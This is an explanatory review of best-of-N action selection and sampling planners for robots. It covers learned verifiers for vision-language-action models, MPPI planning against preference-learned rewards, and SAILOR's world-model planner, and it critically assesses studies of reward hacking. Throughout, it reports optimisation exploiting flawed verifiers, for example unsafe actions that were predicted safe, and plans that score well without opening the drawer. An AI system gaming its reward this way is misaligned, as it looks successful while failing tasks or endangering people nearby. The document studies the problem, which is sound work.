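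More samples do not reduce the error in the final choice. He et al. bound the loss from this error by $2\varepsilon\sqrt{\bar C}$ plus the learned reward's error on the best answer. Here $\varepsilon$ is again the learned reward's root-mean-square error, and $1/\bar C$ is the probability that the model writes the best answer in one attempt. If the model takes the right step 80% of the time and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the first term is 0.19 for an answer of 20 steps. Beyond 35 steps it exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing.

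## Choosing among sampled robot actions with a learned verifier

A language model usually submits one finished answer, but a robot has to choose a new action every fraction of a second, and each choice affects what it faces next. Many general-purpose robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the eggplant in the basket" and outputs movements. Best-of-N works with a VLA as follows:

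1. Sample N candidate actions for the current image and instruction. Each candidate is a single movement or an action chunk, a short run of movements.
2. Score every candidate with a verifier.
3. Execute the candidate with the highest score.
4. Take a new image and start again, until the task is done or time runs out.

Repeating the selection at every decision makes the search stronger than a single best-of-N choice, because KL divergences add up over an episode. Picking the best of 16 actions has a KL divergence of at most 1.84. Over 40 decisions the total can reach 74, whereas picking the best of 16 complete episodes would still give at most 1.84. Much of this divergence is harmless, since in many situations all the candidates do nearly the same thing. But if a verifier slightly overrates movements to the left, the robot can drift further left at every step until it reaches positions the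 training data never covered.

Computing time keeps the number of samples small in practice. In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) needed about 650 milliseconds to sample and score 16 candidate actions, which allows roughly 1.5 decisions a second. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, Zhang and Shah (2026) ran their robot at 15 steps a second with only five candidates.

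### Learning to recognise an expert's action

Kwok and colleagues first measured how much a perfect selector could reduce action error. They took 1,000 moments from Bridge V2, a dataset of more than 40,000 recorded robot episodes, and sampled 10,000 actions for each. An oracle then picked the action closest to the expert's. With OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA, this reduced the distance to the expert's action by 59.3%. The error fell roughly as a power law in the number of samples.

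This result describes the proposals, not any verifier, as coverage does for maths problems. The oracle knows the expert's action, so it can make even poor proposals look good. When it chose among more than 100 completely random actions, it beat OpenVLA's greedy choice, the action the model rates most probable. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced the error further in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* by also rephrasing the instruction, which makes the candidates more varied. Their error curves also assume an oracle.

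RoboMonkey's real verifier learned from 20 million comparisons made without human judges. For each recorded moment, Kwok and colleagues sampled actions from a robot policy, grouped them into a few distinct ones and compared every pair, preferring the action closer to the expert's. They then trained a vision-language model on these preferences with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that also accounts for how much closer the preferred action was. *E-TTS* (2026) trains its action verifier in much the same way.

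On a real robot arm, RoboMonkey samples five actions from OpenVLA, fits a normal distribution to their positions and rotations, and draws 16 candidates from it. A majority vote decides whether the gripper should be open. Kwok and colleagues tested RoboMonkey on four tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, such as lifting a hammer into a basket. RoboMonkey succeeded in 60% of 40 trials, compared with 35% for OpenVLA alone and 30% for OpenVLA with V-GPS, an older verifier from *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024).

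RoboMonkey succeeded in ten more trials than OpenVLA, while V-GPS succeeded in two fewer, a difference that could easily be chance. V-GPS also ran with 10 candidates and a soft selection rule in this comparison. In their tests on real robots, Nakamoto and colleagues used 50 candidates and always took the highest-scoring one, and V-GPS raised the success rate of a different policy from 24% to 44%.

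RoboMonkey also outperformed OpenVLA in simulation. On four tasks in SIMPLER, a simulator built to match real-robot results, its success rate averaged 47.5%, about 9 points above OpenVLA's. This lead is probably slightly inflated, because Kwok and colleagues report RoboMonkey's best result from six sampling settings on each task, while OpenVLA alone had no such settings to vary. On ten longer tasks, fine-tuning the verifier along with OpenVLA raised the success rate from 49.8% to 56.5%.

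### How strong is the evidence of robustness?

Kwok and colleagues also tested whether sampling more candidates leads to reward hacking. They sampled up to 64 actions from OpenVLA at each of 1,000 recorded moments and measured the distance between the chosen action and the expert's. With 64 candidates, RoboMonkey's error was 21% lower than that of greedy decoding. V-GPS reduced the error by only 6%, and its error grew again beyond 8 candidates. They concluded that their verifier is robust to reward hacking.

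The test measures the same distance that the verifier learned to predict, so it mainly shows that the verifier learned its training target well. Actions closer to the expert's don't always succeed more often. A robot can pick up a cup from the opposite side to the expert and still succeed, or come within a few millimetres of the expert's action and knock the cup over. V-GPS brought OpenVLA's actions closer to the expert's, yet OpenVLA succeeded less often in SIMPLER with V-GPS than without it. The test also puts V-GPS at a disadvantage, because its training target was task success.

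The 1,000 moments came from the same pool of data as the training comparisons, so the verifier may have seen some of them before. Kwok and colleagues ran another test on held-out episodes with new instructions and surroundings, where training the verifier on comparisons gave 6% lower error at 64 candidates than training it to predict the distance directly. That is a good reason to train on comparisons, but this test also measured distance rather than success.

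A limit of 64 candidates is also low. Cobbe and colleagues' maths verifier kept improving up to about 400 samples before accuracy fell, and a test that stopped at 64 would have missed the decline. Kwok and colleagues plot success in SIMPLER against the number of training comparisons, where it rises from 37.5% to 46.3%, but not against the number of candidates. Their claim of robustness therefore has no closed-loop test, in which the robot carries out its chosen actions and continues from the resulting state.

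*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 robot verifiers and found three ways of validating them: agreement with human labels, the performance of policies trained on them, and behaviour under reward hacking. RoboMonkey's test with 64 candidates is closest to an agreement test, but uses recorded expert actions as the labels.

### Success rates as the number of candidates grows

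Nakamoto and colleagues had already run a closed-loop test of this kind in 2024. Their method, V-GPS, uses a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow an action. They trained it on recorded demonstrations, treating the last three steps of each as success. They compared two training algorithms, IQL and Cal-QL. Cal-QL lowers its estimates for actions unlike those in the data. The table shows success rates in SIMPLER with Octo-small, a 27-million-parameter policy.

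| Task and value function | No search | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggplant in basket, IQL | 49% | 59% | 47% | 42% | 35% |
| Eggplant in basket, Cal-QL | 49% | 77% | 81% | 84% | 63% |
| Pick up a can, IQL | 31% | 30% | 37% | 31% | 37% |
| Pick up a can, Cal-QL | 31% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 36% |

On the eggplant task, IQL raises the success rate with 10 candidates and clearly lowers it with 100. Nakamoto and colleagues attribute the decline to exploitation of the value function. They describe Cal-QL as more robust, and it is, but its success rate also drops by 21 points between 50 and 100 candidates. If each figure rests on 300 trials, the number they normally used for this policy, the standard error would be about 3 points, so these changes are too large to be noise. Choosing at random among the candidates gave 49%, the same as no search, so the value function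 is responsible for both the gains and the losses.

Had the test stopped at 50 candidates, Cal-QL would have seemed to improve steadily. The same caution applies to newer verifiers with shorter tests.

*DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a very small network to score each candidate action from a vision-language-action model's (VLA's) internal representation of it. The training data were the VLA's own attempts, labelled only by whether the whole attempt succeeded. Training gives more weight to moments when the VLA's sampled actions disagree, such as just before a grasp, because the choice probably matters more there. To check this, Park and colleagues restarted a simulator from 500 saved states and measured how much choosing the best candidate would raise the chance of success. This gain had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the disagreement among samples.

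They then compared DIVER with four other selection rules on long simulated tasks, using the VLA π0.

| Selection rule | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVER | 84.0% | 86.3% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| SVM, trained on successes and failures with equal weights | 82.8% | 85.2% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| TACO, prefers actions that resemble its training data | 84.2% | 83.0% | 83.5% | 85.0% |
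| MG-Select, prefers actions that depend on the instruction | 82.0% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 86.3% |
| KDPE, prefers the most typical candidate | 83.5% | 84.5% | 82.8% | 82.3% |

Without search, π0 succeeded 83.5% of the time. DIVER's success rate rises with the number of candidates, with no sign of levelling off at 32. With π0.5, a newer VLA, the rate rises from 93.5% without search to 97.5%, which leaves little room for improvement. KDPE does slightly worse than no search, but each figure averages three runs of 200 test episodes, so a difference of one or two points may be noise.

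DIVER may stay reliable as the number of candidates grows because it learned from the successes and failures of the same VLA that proposes them. V-GPS learned from demonstrations but ranked another policy's actions, some of which may have been unlike any in the demonstrations. The evidence for this explanation is weak because the two verifiers differ in many other ways. DIVER was also tested with at most 32 candidates, and V-GPS with Cal-QL was still improving at 50.

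On a real robot, Park and colleagues tested only N = 16. DIVER raised the success rate from 58.3% to 71.9% over 96 trials, and the same network trained with equal weights reached 65.6%.

### Choosing without a verifier

*Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents MG-Select, which uses the VLA's own probabilities instead of a verifier. MG-Select runs the VLA once with its full input and once with part of the input hidden, such as the instruction. It then picks the candidate action for which the two sets of probabilities have the largest KL divergence. A large divergence suggests that the VLA is confident in the action because of the instruction, and not just because the movement is common.

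Jang and colleagues measured success on 24 simulated kitchen tasks with up to 64 candidates.

| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.1% | 46.9% | 46.1% | 46.6% | 48.4% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the first four candidates. The small dip after that is probably not reward hacking. Each figure comes from 3,600 trials and has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Jang and colleagues also tuned other parts of the method on the same tasks with four candidates, which could slightly inflate the result at N = 4.

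A plateau is unsurprising for a score based on confidence, because a VLA can be confident in a wrong action. In Park and colleagues' comparison, however, their version of MG-Select did worse than no search with 4 and 8 candidates and better with 32. This version approximates the original formula, because π0 doesn't provide the probabilities that the formula needs.

### When the verifier has too little data

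Bakshi and Bose tested best-of-N with much smaller verifiers on two simulated tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate. They generated candidates by adding noise to one action from a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. They trained the verifiers on 500 or 2,000 synthetic comparisons.

| Action executed at each step | Return on drawer | Return on plate |
|---|---|---|
| The copied policy's action, without noise | 898 | 1,111 |
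| One noisy action | 755 | 878 |
| Best of N with a perfect verifier, at every N | 898 | 1,111 |
| Best of N with 500 comparisons, from N = 16 | 530 | 375 |

With 500 comparisons, selecting actions with the verifier was much worse than executing one noisy action chosen at random. On the plate task, it was already worse with four candidates. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat one noisy action at every number of candidates on both tasks.

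However, a single noisy action is an easy baseline to beat, because the noise lowers the score by 143 points on the drawer task and 233 on the plate task. Even a perfect verifier only recovers this loss, which an engineer could avoid more simply by not adding noise. RoboMonkey also draws its candidates at random around a few sampled actions, so the action at the centre of that distribution would be a useful baseline alongside greedy decoding.

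These results show that best-of-N can fail at the sample counts robots already use if the verifier is poor enough. They don't contradict RoboMonkey's results, because its verifier is a far larger network and learned from 40,000 times as many comparisons as the weaker verifier here.

### Actions that only look safe

Success rates leave out harm done along the way, so *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also counts safety violations. Khattar and colleagues used π0.5 on 60 simulated task cases with safety rules, such as not touching a nearby human hand. Their verifier is a physics simulator, not a learned model. It predicts the next five steps for each candidate and scores both safety and progress. They added known errors to the simulator, which let them compare each flawed verifier with a perfect one.

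| Verifier, with 75 candidates | Tasks completed safely | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No search (one candidate) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Predicts that the arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Predicts that the arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Object positions off by about 10 cm | 44.5% | 9.8% |

Averaged over all tasks, none of the flawed verifiers does worse than no search, but they lose much of the safety benefit. The perfect verifier reaches about 50% with five candidates and then levels off. Prediction errors can't explain that plateau, so the likely causes are the quality of the candidates and the short five-step prediction.

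Performance on some groups of tasks does get worse with more candidates. On one group of obstacle tasks with the position errors, increasing the number of candidates from 30 to 75 raised the average predicted reward from 0.182 to 0.202. The perfect simulator's score for the same actions fell slightly, and safe completions dropped from 16 to 10 out of 50. Khattar and colleagues chose such examples after seeing the results, so the examples show that declines can happen but not how common they are.

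Khattar and colleagues also counted how often unsafe actions were chosen after the verifier had predicted them to be safe. Using saved decisions from runs with the position errors, they discarded every candidate that the verifier predicted to be unsafe and picked the remaining one with the best progress score. This rule chose an unsafe action at 95 decisions with the first 5 candidates and at 161 with all 75. Part of the increase may come from 268 decisions that the 5-candidate count leaves out because the verifier predicted none of those candidates to be safe. However, such mistakes also increased in separate runs with the two kinds of arm error, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42, and those counts left out no decisions.

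Filtering out actions the verifier predicts are unsafe cannot prevent these mistakes, and measuring only task completion can miss them. When the task was to place a banana, the robot finished every time, but episodes with a violation rose from 4 in 10 with 5 candidates to 8 in 10 with 50.

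## Robot planners that search against a preference reward

A robot that ranks sampled actions looks only a movement or two ahead, but an MPPI planner scores whole plans, so an error in its reward can lead the robot towards states many steps away. Bakshi and Bose measured how such errors affect the true return when the reward is learned from preference comparisons.

### Separating the reward's errors from other failures

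A planning robot can fail because its learned reward is wrong or because its world model mispredicts where a plan will lead. Bakshi and Bose ruled out the second cause by rolling out plans in the same physics simulator that the robot acts in. This makes every prediction exact, so the planner can be wrong only about how good the outcome is. Comparison with the perfect scorer controls for other possible causes of failure, such as the 20-step horizon and the noise in the plans.

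In the main experiment, the number of plans stayed at 256 while the temperature was lowered from 3 (gentle search) to 0.01 (hard search). The experiment therefore doesn't directly test the effect of drawing more plans, although at 0.01 the planner acts much like best-of-256 over plans.

Two of the simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the one-legged hopper, are walkers. The other main tasks are opening a drawer, sliding a plate and opening a window, all from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The labels came from three kinds of sources.

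| Task | Who compared the clips | Pairs | Agreement with the true ranking | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Crowd workers | 2,000 | 73% | 10–15% |
| Hopper | Crowd workers | 2,000 | 64% | 10–15% |
| Arm tasks | A program that makes random errors | Up to 2,000 | 86–88% | – |
| Drawer | One of the two researchers | 300 | 97.6% of decided pairs | 18% |
| Plate | The researchers | 300 | 97.2% of decided pairs | 17% |

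The researchers labelled pairs of clips blind, watching the two clips side by side in random order, and could answer "can't tell". On the drawer task, the second researcher labelled a set of pairs that overlapped with the first's, and they agreed on all 73 shared pairs where neither answered "can't tell".

On the arm tasks, the base plan comes from a policy trained to copy ten scripted demonstrations. The labelled clips also include 100 attempts by this policy, with varying amounts of noise added to its actions. For each set of labels, Bakshi and Bose trained five small reward networks from different random seeds and tested each from two start states, which gives 10 runs per figure. They ran standard MPPI 20 times in each of the five settings tabulated below, and the perfect scorer 20 times on each of the two walkers.

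### What harder search did to the true return

The table gives average true returns. "Equal weights" means that the planner averages its 256 plans without regard to their scores.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weights | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
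| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

The drawer task with human labels is the most extreme case. Gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but at each temperature of 0.1 or below, the planner never opened it in 20 runs. The copied policy opened it in all 10 runs without a planner. The planner's return of 216 is 76% below the copied policy's 898. It is above zero because the simulator's reward also gives partial credit. Adding the second researcher's labels, which brought the total to 500, did not help.

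With 500 synthetic labels, even gentle search did worse than equal weights on both the drawer and plate tasks. Under hard search, the drawer stayed shut in 9 of 20 runs. The plate task still succeeded in 15 of 20 runs, but its return fell by more than half, so the success count alone understates the damage.

On HalfCheetah, return fell from 480 to 262 with the learned reward but rose from 884 to 980 with the perfect scorer, so the learned reward caused the decline. It is less clear whether hard search is worse than no search. Hard search slightly outperformed equal weights, and the copied policy's return of 412 has a standard error of 114, so the true difference between hard search and the copied policy could be small.

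The hopper result is weak evidence of reward hacking. The perfect scorer's return also fell, from 575 to 396, because the hopper toppled before the end of most episodes at temperatures of 1 and below. A 20-step plan can earn a high true return and still leave the robot about to fall. Under hard search, the learned reward's return was only 40 points below the perfect scorer's, less than the standard error of the difference.

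Search helped on the window task at every number of labels tested. Equal weights earned 295, and hard search earned between 375 and 392. Bakshi and Bose explain this by how much the noise lowers the return. Adding noise to the copied policy's plan usually lowers its true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and selection with the learned reward recovers only part of that loss. On the window task, the noise lowers the return by only 0.33 standard deviations, and selection raises it by 0.7 to 1.0. Search showed no effect either way on a fourth arm task, pressing a button. Hard search still lowered the return when Bakshi and Bose changed the planning horizon or the amount of noise, except on HalfCheetah with less noise.

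Within each task, the true return plotted against the distance moved, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, fell near the curve $d(a - bd)$ that Gao and colleagues had fitted to language models, with $R^2$ between 0.79 and 0.99. The return peaked at distances of about 1.2 and 1.0 on the two walkers. A planner moves that far when it weights its best 61 or 94 of 256 plans equally, so the return began to fall long before the search narrowed to a single plan. With 500 labels, the return on the drawer and the plate fell from the first step, so no temperature would have made search worthwhile there.

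### Two patterns of failure

To find the cause, Bakshi and Bose used the learned reward to score the episodes the robot actually carried out, then compared the totals under gentle and hard search.

On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the total learned reward rose sharply while the true return fell. The paper concludes that the planner was reaching states that the learned reward overrates. In one recorded episode, the arm lifted its hand into a corner of the workspace that no labelled clip had covered, and stayed there.

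On the plate, and with human labels, the learned total fell too. This can happen even though the planner picks plans for their high learned returns, because a plan's score depends on all 20 of its actions and the robot executes only the first before drawing new plans. If errors about the later actions made the score high, the next round may well favour a different plan, and the robot never collects the reward the first plan seemed to offer. In a recorded drawer episode with human labels, the hand made its pulling movement about 10 cm short of the handle. Bakshi and Bose describe this pattern as the optimizer's curse in closed loop.

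Their breakdown of the returns supports this account better for the plate than for the drawer. On the plate, the selection gains were positive, so the chosen plans were better than average over 20 steps. The loss came from the horizon gap, meaning that the executed actions left the robot worse placed for the rest of the episode. On the drawer with human labels, the selection gains over an episode summed to −373, compared with +632 for the perfect scorer. Errors independent of the true return cannot make selection worse than a random choice on average, so the human-label reward must have systematically ranked worse plans higher, which the optimizer's curse alone does not explain. With 500 synthetic labels, the sum was −151. Bakshi and Bose present the two patterns as their interpretation, not as proven mechanisms.

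Unfamiliar states alone do not explain the failures. On the window task, most states the robot visited were outside the labelled data even without search, yet search still helped.

### Accurate labels that left out the close pairs

The human labels for the drawer task were the most accurate that Bakshi and Bose collected, and the reward trained on them predicted held-out labels better than any other. Yet planning with that reward gave the worst results. They traced this to 55 of the 300 pairs, in which the researcher could not tell the two clips apart, because training on a tie pushes the two clips' scores together.

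Several controls on the same 300 pairs narrow down the cause. Each was followed by hard search.

| Labels used for training | Drawer opened |
|---|---|
| Human labels, including 55 ties | 0 of 20 |
| All 300 pairs in their true order | 6 of 10 |
| 55 pairs dropped at random | 6 of 10 |
| Only the pairs that the person decided, in their true order | 0 of 10 |

The last row rules out the roughly six mistakes in the decided labels as the cause of the damage. It also rules out the ties themselves, since this control leaves them out. Nor are 245 pairs too few in general, since dropping 55 at random did no such damage. The reward lacked the order of the close pairs. A difference of six in ten against none in ten would arise by chance about 1% of the time if the runs were independent, but they are not fully independent because each set of ten shares five reward networks.

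Close pairs matter because the planner mostly compares plans that differ only a little. Its 256 plans all start from the same state and are noisy copies of one base plan. Many of the labelled clips, however, differ a lot, since some show nearly clean attempts and others show attempts with heavy noise. Obvious pairs also soon contribute little to training. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a pair's effect on the scores is proportional to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer. That probability is 50% when the two clips have equal scores and under 2% once the preferred clip scores four points higher.

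The synthetic labels were less accurate, but the program always gave an answer. On close pairs it picked the better clip somewhat more than half the time, which over many pairs provides information that "can't tell" answers do not.

This explanation fits the drawer task well but is incomplete. The drawer stayed shut in 4 of 10 runs even with every pair in its true order. On the plate task, where the researchers left 17% of pairs undecided, hard search achieved a return of 1,066 with 300 human labels, but only 499 with synthetic labels on the same pairs. With 500 human labels, the return fell to 681.

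### How many labels are enough?

Bakshi and Bose repeated the drawer experiment with five numbers of synthetic labels and measured the initial slope, the change in true return as search first moves away from equal weights. The slope rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the labels and crossed zero at about 1,200 labels. With 2,000 labels, gentle search earned 899 and hard search earned 948, 50 points more than the copied policy. The perfect scorer beat the copied policy by 192 points, so the learned reward delivered only about a quarter of the possible gain.

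They found no safe number of labels for the plate task. With 2,000 labels, the return fell from 977 under gentle search to 319 under hard search, lower than the 436 with 500 labels. On the window task, the smallest set of labels was already enough. The figure of 1,200 therefore describes only one task, with one source of labels and one width of noise. Their theory also gives a reason to expect such differences, since it requires more labels when proposals vary more widely.

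### Learned dynamics, camera images and a real arm

Real robots rarely have an exact simulator to plan in, so Bakshi and Bose repeated two tasks with a world model made of five networks trained on the recorded data. With the perfect scorer, hard search still beat the copied policy, with returns of 688 on HalfCheetah and 1,013 on the drawer. The learned reward's errors remained harmful even with imperfect predictions, as harder search lowered the return from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer.

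They then used the same 500 drawer labels to train a reward on 64-by-64-pixel camera images instead of exact positions. It predicted held-out labels about as well as the original reward, but hard search opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs. The return fell from 791 to 283, so the image-based reward did worse under hard search than the position-based one.

All the experiments were run in simulation with small reward networks. The checks with learned dynamics and images cover only HalfCheetah and the drawer. The human labels on the arm came from two people who were also running the study. Most figures average only 10 runs. A larger reward model trained on many robots might make smaller errors on close pairs, but the experiments did not test one.

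Some evidence comes from a physical robot, though it concerns training a policy, not planning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, fine-tuned a policy in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores camera images of a robot's attempt. They then ran the fine-tuned policy on a Franka arm for 120 trials. The success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, but the share of trials in which the arm opened the wrong drawer and failed the task rose from 8.3% to 24.2%. After the same training with the simulator's own success signal, this share was 10.0%.

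Their explanation also applies to MPPI, which also weights each option by the exponential of its score. Most failed attempts make little progress and score low. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores much higher, so optimisation makes both this mistake and real successes more common. This can happen even when the reward ranks the right drawer above the wrong one.

### Planners that succeeded with preference rewards

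*Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues, 2025) reports good results from planning with a preference reward. The task was to bring three simulated masses joined by springs to rest. A program compared pairs of trajectories by a hidden cost, and the controller had to learn that cost from the comparisons. The controller solved for the plan with the lowest learned cost instead of sampling plans, so it searched as hard as possible against what it had learned.

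| Labelled pairs | Test pairs in the right order | Average true cost (1.00 with the hidden cost itself) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random costs) | 82.6% | 1.83 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.36 |
| 60 | 94.8% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.23 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.01 |

Exact optimisation did no harm here because the learned cost and the hidden cost were both quadratic, and the learned cost had only 24 parameters. Enough comparisons therefore determine the learned cost everywhere, including on trajectories that no one has labelled. A neural network with thousands of parameters can fit the same comparisons and still be wrong on other trajectories.

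In a second test, the program labelled the trajectory that came to rest sooner as better and broke ties in favour of smaller forces. No quadratic cost can express this rule exactly. Even in this simple system, a cost learned from 20 labelled pairs predicted preferences better than random costs but controlled the masses worse. It put 90.6% of test pairs in the right order, against 83.2%, but the masses took a median of 16 time steps to settle, against 10 with random costs. With 100 pairs or more, the learned cost's median fell to 8 or 9.

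El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, reduced the number of labels needed by choosing which pairs to label. They started with 20 labelled pairs and added 20 more. One of their methods picks pairs for which the learned cost does not clearly favour either trajectory, and whose trajectories differ from each other and from earlier pairs. Another runs the current controller and compares its trajectory with that of an older one. With 40 labels, each method produced a controller about as good as one trained on 300. The simulated judge preferred the new controllers to the 300-label one from 101 and 98 of 200 start states. The count of 40 slightly understates the labelling needed, because after each new label they trained the cost twice and kept the version that settled faster in tests, which would take further human judgements in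 practice.

Their first method avoids pairs of nearly identical trajectories, whereas the drawer experiment suggests that a sampling planner needs such pairs. The two findings need not conflict. A quadratic cost learned from clear differences also gets small differences right, because the same 24 numbers determine both, but this is not guaranteed for a neural network.

The closest counterpart to the MPPI experiments is *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, in which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also planned in an exact simulator with neural-network rewards. They used 256 to 1,024 plans and temperatures of 0.005 to 0.01. These temperatures look as low as those in Bakshi and Bose's hard search, but the rewards are on different scales, so the search strengths are not directly comparable. With error-free labels from a program, their planner scored 459 on a walking task,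 compared with 473 when planning with the true reward. It scored 138 against 149 on swinging up a pole, but did much worse at getting a humanoid to stand, scoring 135 against 210.

Xie and colleagues collected labels in ten rounds. In each round, the planner used the current reward to generate new trajectories, and the program compared segments on which the 16 reward networks disagreed. States that the planner found and the reward overrated could therefore appear in the next comparisons. The paper's main contribution, a training method that tolerates wrong labels, does not explain the good results with correct labels, because a baseline trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula on labels collected in the same way earned 444 on the walking task. A more likely reason is that each round added labels for the planner's new trajectories. Labelling the planner's trajectories also helped in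 Bakshi and Bose's tests.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach on Meta-World. Before each action, its planner draws 512 plans, keeps the 64 best, recentres on them and repeats this six times. It adds a bonus for plans on which its networks disagree, so that the robot seeks situations where new labels would be informative. Training used between 500 and 10,000 simulated labels depending on the task, with 5,000 for the drawer. Averaged over training, the success rate across ten tasks was 76.1%, compared with 62.6% for a version without the bonus or its matching rule for choosing pairs. Two methods that learn a policy without planning reached about 61%. On the drawer task, the success rate was 77.7% with the bonus and 43.7% without it.

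The planner controls the robot only while labels keep arriving, and a learned policy takes over afterwards, so these figures do not show that the planner could safely search against a finished reward. At 25 labels every 2,500 steps, the drawer task's labels run out about halfway through the million-step run. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) describe a related weakness in *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. Earlier studies mainly judged a learned reward by testing the policy trained alongside it, but a reward can pass that test and still fail when a new policy learns from it.

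Bakshi and Bose tested a planner modelled on UBP2 with fixed rewards. With the perfect scorer, it was the strongest optimiser they tried. With a reward learned from 500 synthetic labels, it opened the drawer in 2 of 10 runs and never slid the plate to its goal. Its return on the plate task was 68, compared with 1,111 for the copied policy. Neither removing the bonus for disagreement nor limiting the planner to the same amount of computation as MPPI prevented the collapse.

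When Nabail and colleagues turned the bonus into a penalty, so that their planner avoided uncertain plans at test time, success on the drawer task fell from 77.7% to 30.8%. They suspect that disagreement among their networks is useful for deciding what the robot should explore but is a poor measure of risk.

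## Planning inside a learned world model

A robot that sees through cameras usually plans in a world model learned from its own experience, not in an exact simulator like Bakshi and Bose's. The planner then scores each plan as

$$\hat Q = \sum_{h=0}^{k-1}\gamma^h\,\hat r(\hat z_h) + \gamma^k\,\hat V(\hat z_k).$$

Here $\hat z_h$ is the state that the world model predicts after $h$ actions, $\hat r$ is the learned reward, $\hat V$ is the critic, and the discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Each of the three learned parts can make a plan look better than it is. The world model can predict that the gripper will catch a handle it would miss. The learned reward can be too high even for a correctly predicted state, and the critic can overestimate the value of the final state. The planner compares plans only by their total scores, so as it samples more plans, it increasingly favours those with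 large positive errors from any of these sources.

### How SAILOR chooses an action

SAILOR starts from a diffusion policy, a network that produces a short sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Jain and colleagues train this policy to copy between 1 and 100 demonstrations, depending on the task. Given two camera views and the position of the arm, it outputs a base plan of eight actions. The planner then searches for corrections to the base plan, called residuals:

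1. Draw 256 residuals from a normal distribution centred on zero. Each residual changes all eight actions.
2. Add each residual to the base plan and predict the resulting states with the world model. These are latent states, compressed descriptions of what the cameras would show.
3. Score each corrected plan with the formula for $\hat Q$.
4. Keep the best-scoring residuals and refit the mean and spread of the normal distribution to them, using a temperature of 0.5. The paper's text gives the number of these elites as 64, and its table of settings gives 32.
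5. Repeat from step 1 with the refitted distribution, for six rounds in all.
6. Draw one residual from the final distribution, add it to the base plan, execute the first action and start again from the new camera images.

The planner scores 1,536 plans per decision in normal use and 12,288 in the largest test. It then executes an action drawn at random around the weighted average, whereas standard MPPI executes the average itself.

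Most of a plan's score comes from the critic. If every step earned the same reward, the first eight steps would contribute only about 2% of the discounted total over a long run, given SAILOR's discount of 0.997. The critic affects the ranking of plans less than its share of the score suggests, because plans that start from the same state have much of their future in common. But a modest error in the critic can easily outweigh the differences between plans in predicted reward over eight steps.

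### Training on the planner's own attempts

The discriminator that serves as SAILOR's reward learns by lowering the quantity

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}[\hat r(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\hat r(z)].$$

An added penalty discourages the score from changing too steeply between neighbouring states. The reward never receives a label for success or failure.

The critic consists of five networks. To score a plan's final state, the planner averages two of them chosen at random and subtracts a penalty proportional to the standard deviation across all five. Suppose all five networks rate one state at 10 but rate another at 8, 9, 12, 15 and 16. The second state has the higher average across all five, 12, but a penalty of one standard deviation lowers it to 8.8, while the first state stays at 10.

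For the first 20% of the robot's practice, the diffusion policy acts alone. After that, the full planner controls the robot for 3,500 steps at a time. Between these periods, Jain and colleagues update the world model and critic 5,000 times and the reward about 50 times, using the demonstrations and the robot's attempts. Every tenth round, they also train the diffusion policy to copy the planner's choices on the 64 most recent attempts, so the base plan improves too.

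The robot practised for 100,000 to 500,000 steps on each of 12 simulated tasks, which included opening a door, stacking blocks and standing a peg upright. On every task, SAILOR succeeded more often than a diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations. On three of the tasks, the diffusion policy still succeeded less often than SAILOR when it was given up to 200 demonstrations.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the reward could detect failures. They let the diffusion policy run until it failed, went back to a point where success was still possible, and had SAILOR finish the task from there. In the examples they show, the reward separates the failed ending from the successful one, even when the mistake is as small as a narrow miss after a good grasp. However, these mistakes came from the base policy, and a more extensive search could lead to different ones.

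### What the sample sweep tested

Jain and colleagues kept the trained system fixed and varied the number of residuals per round. Success rose as the number increased to 256, the value used in training, and did not decline at 2,048. They conclude that SAILOR is highly robust to reward hacking.

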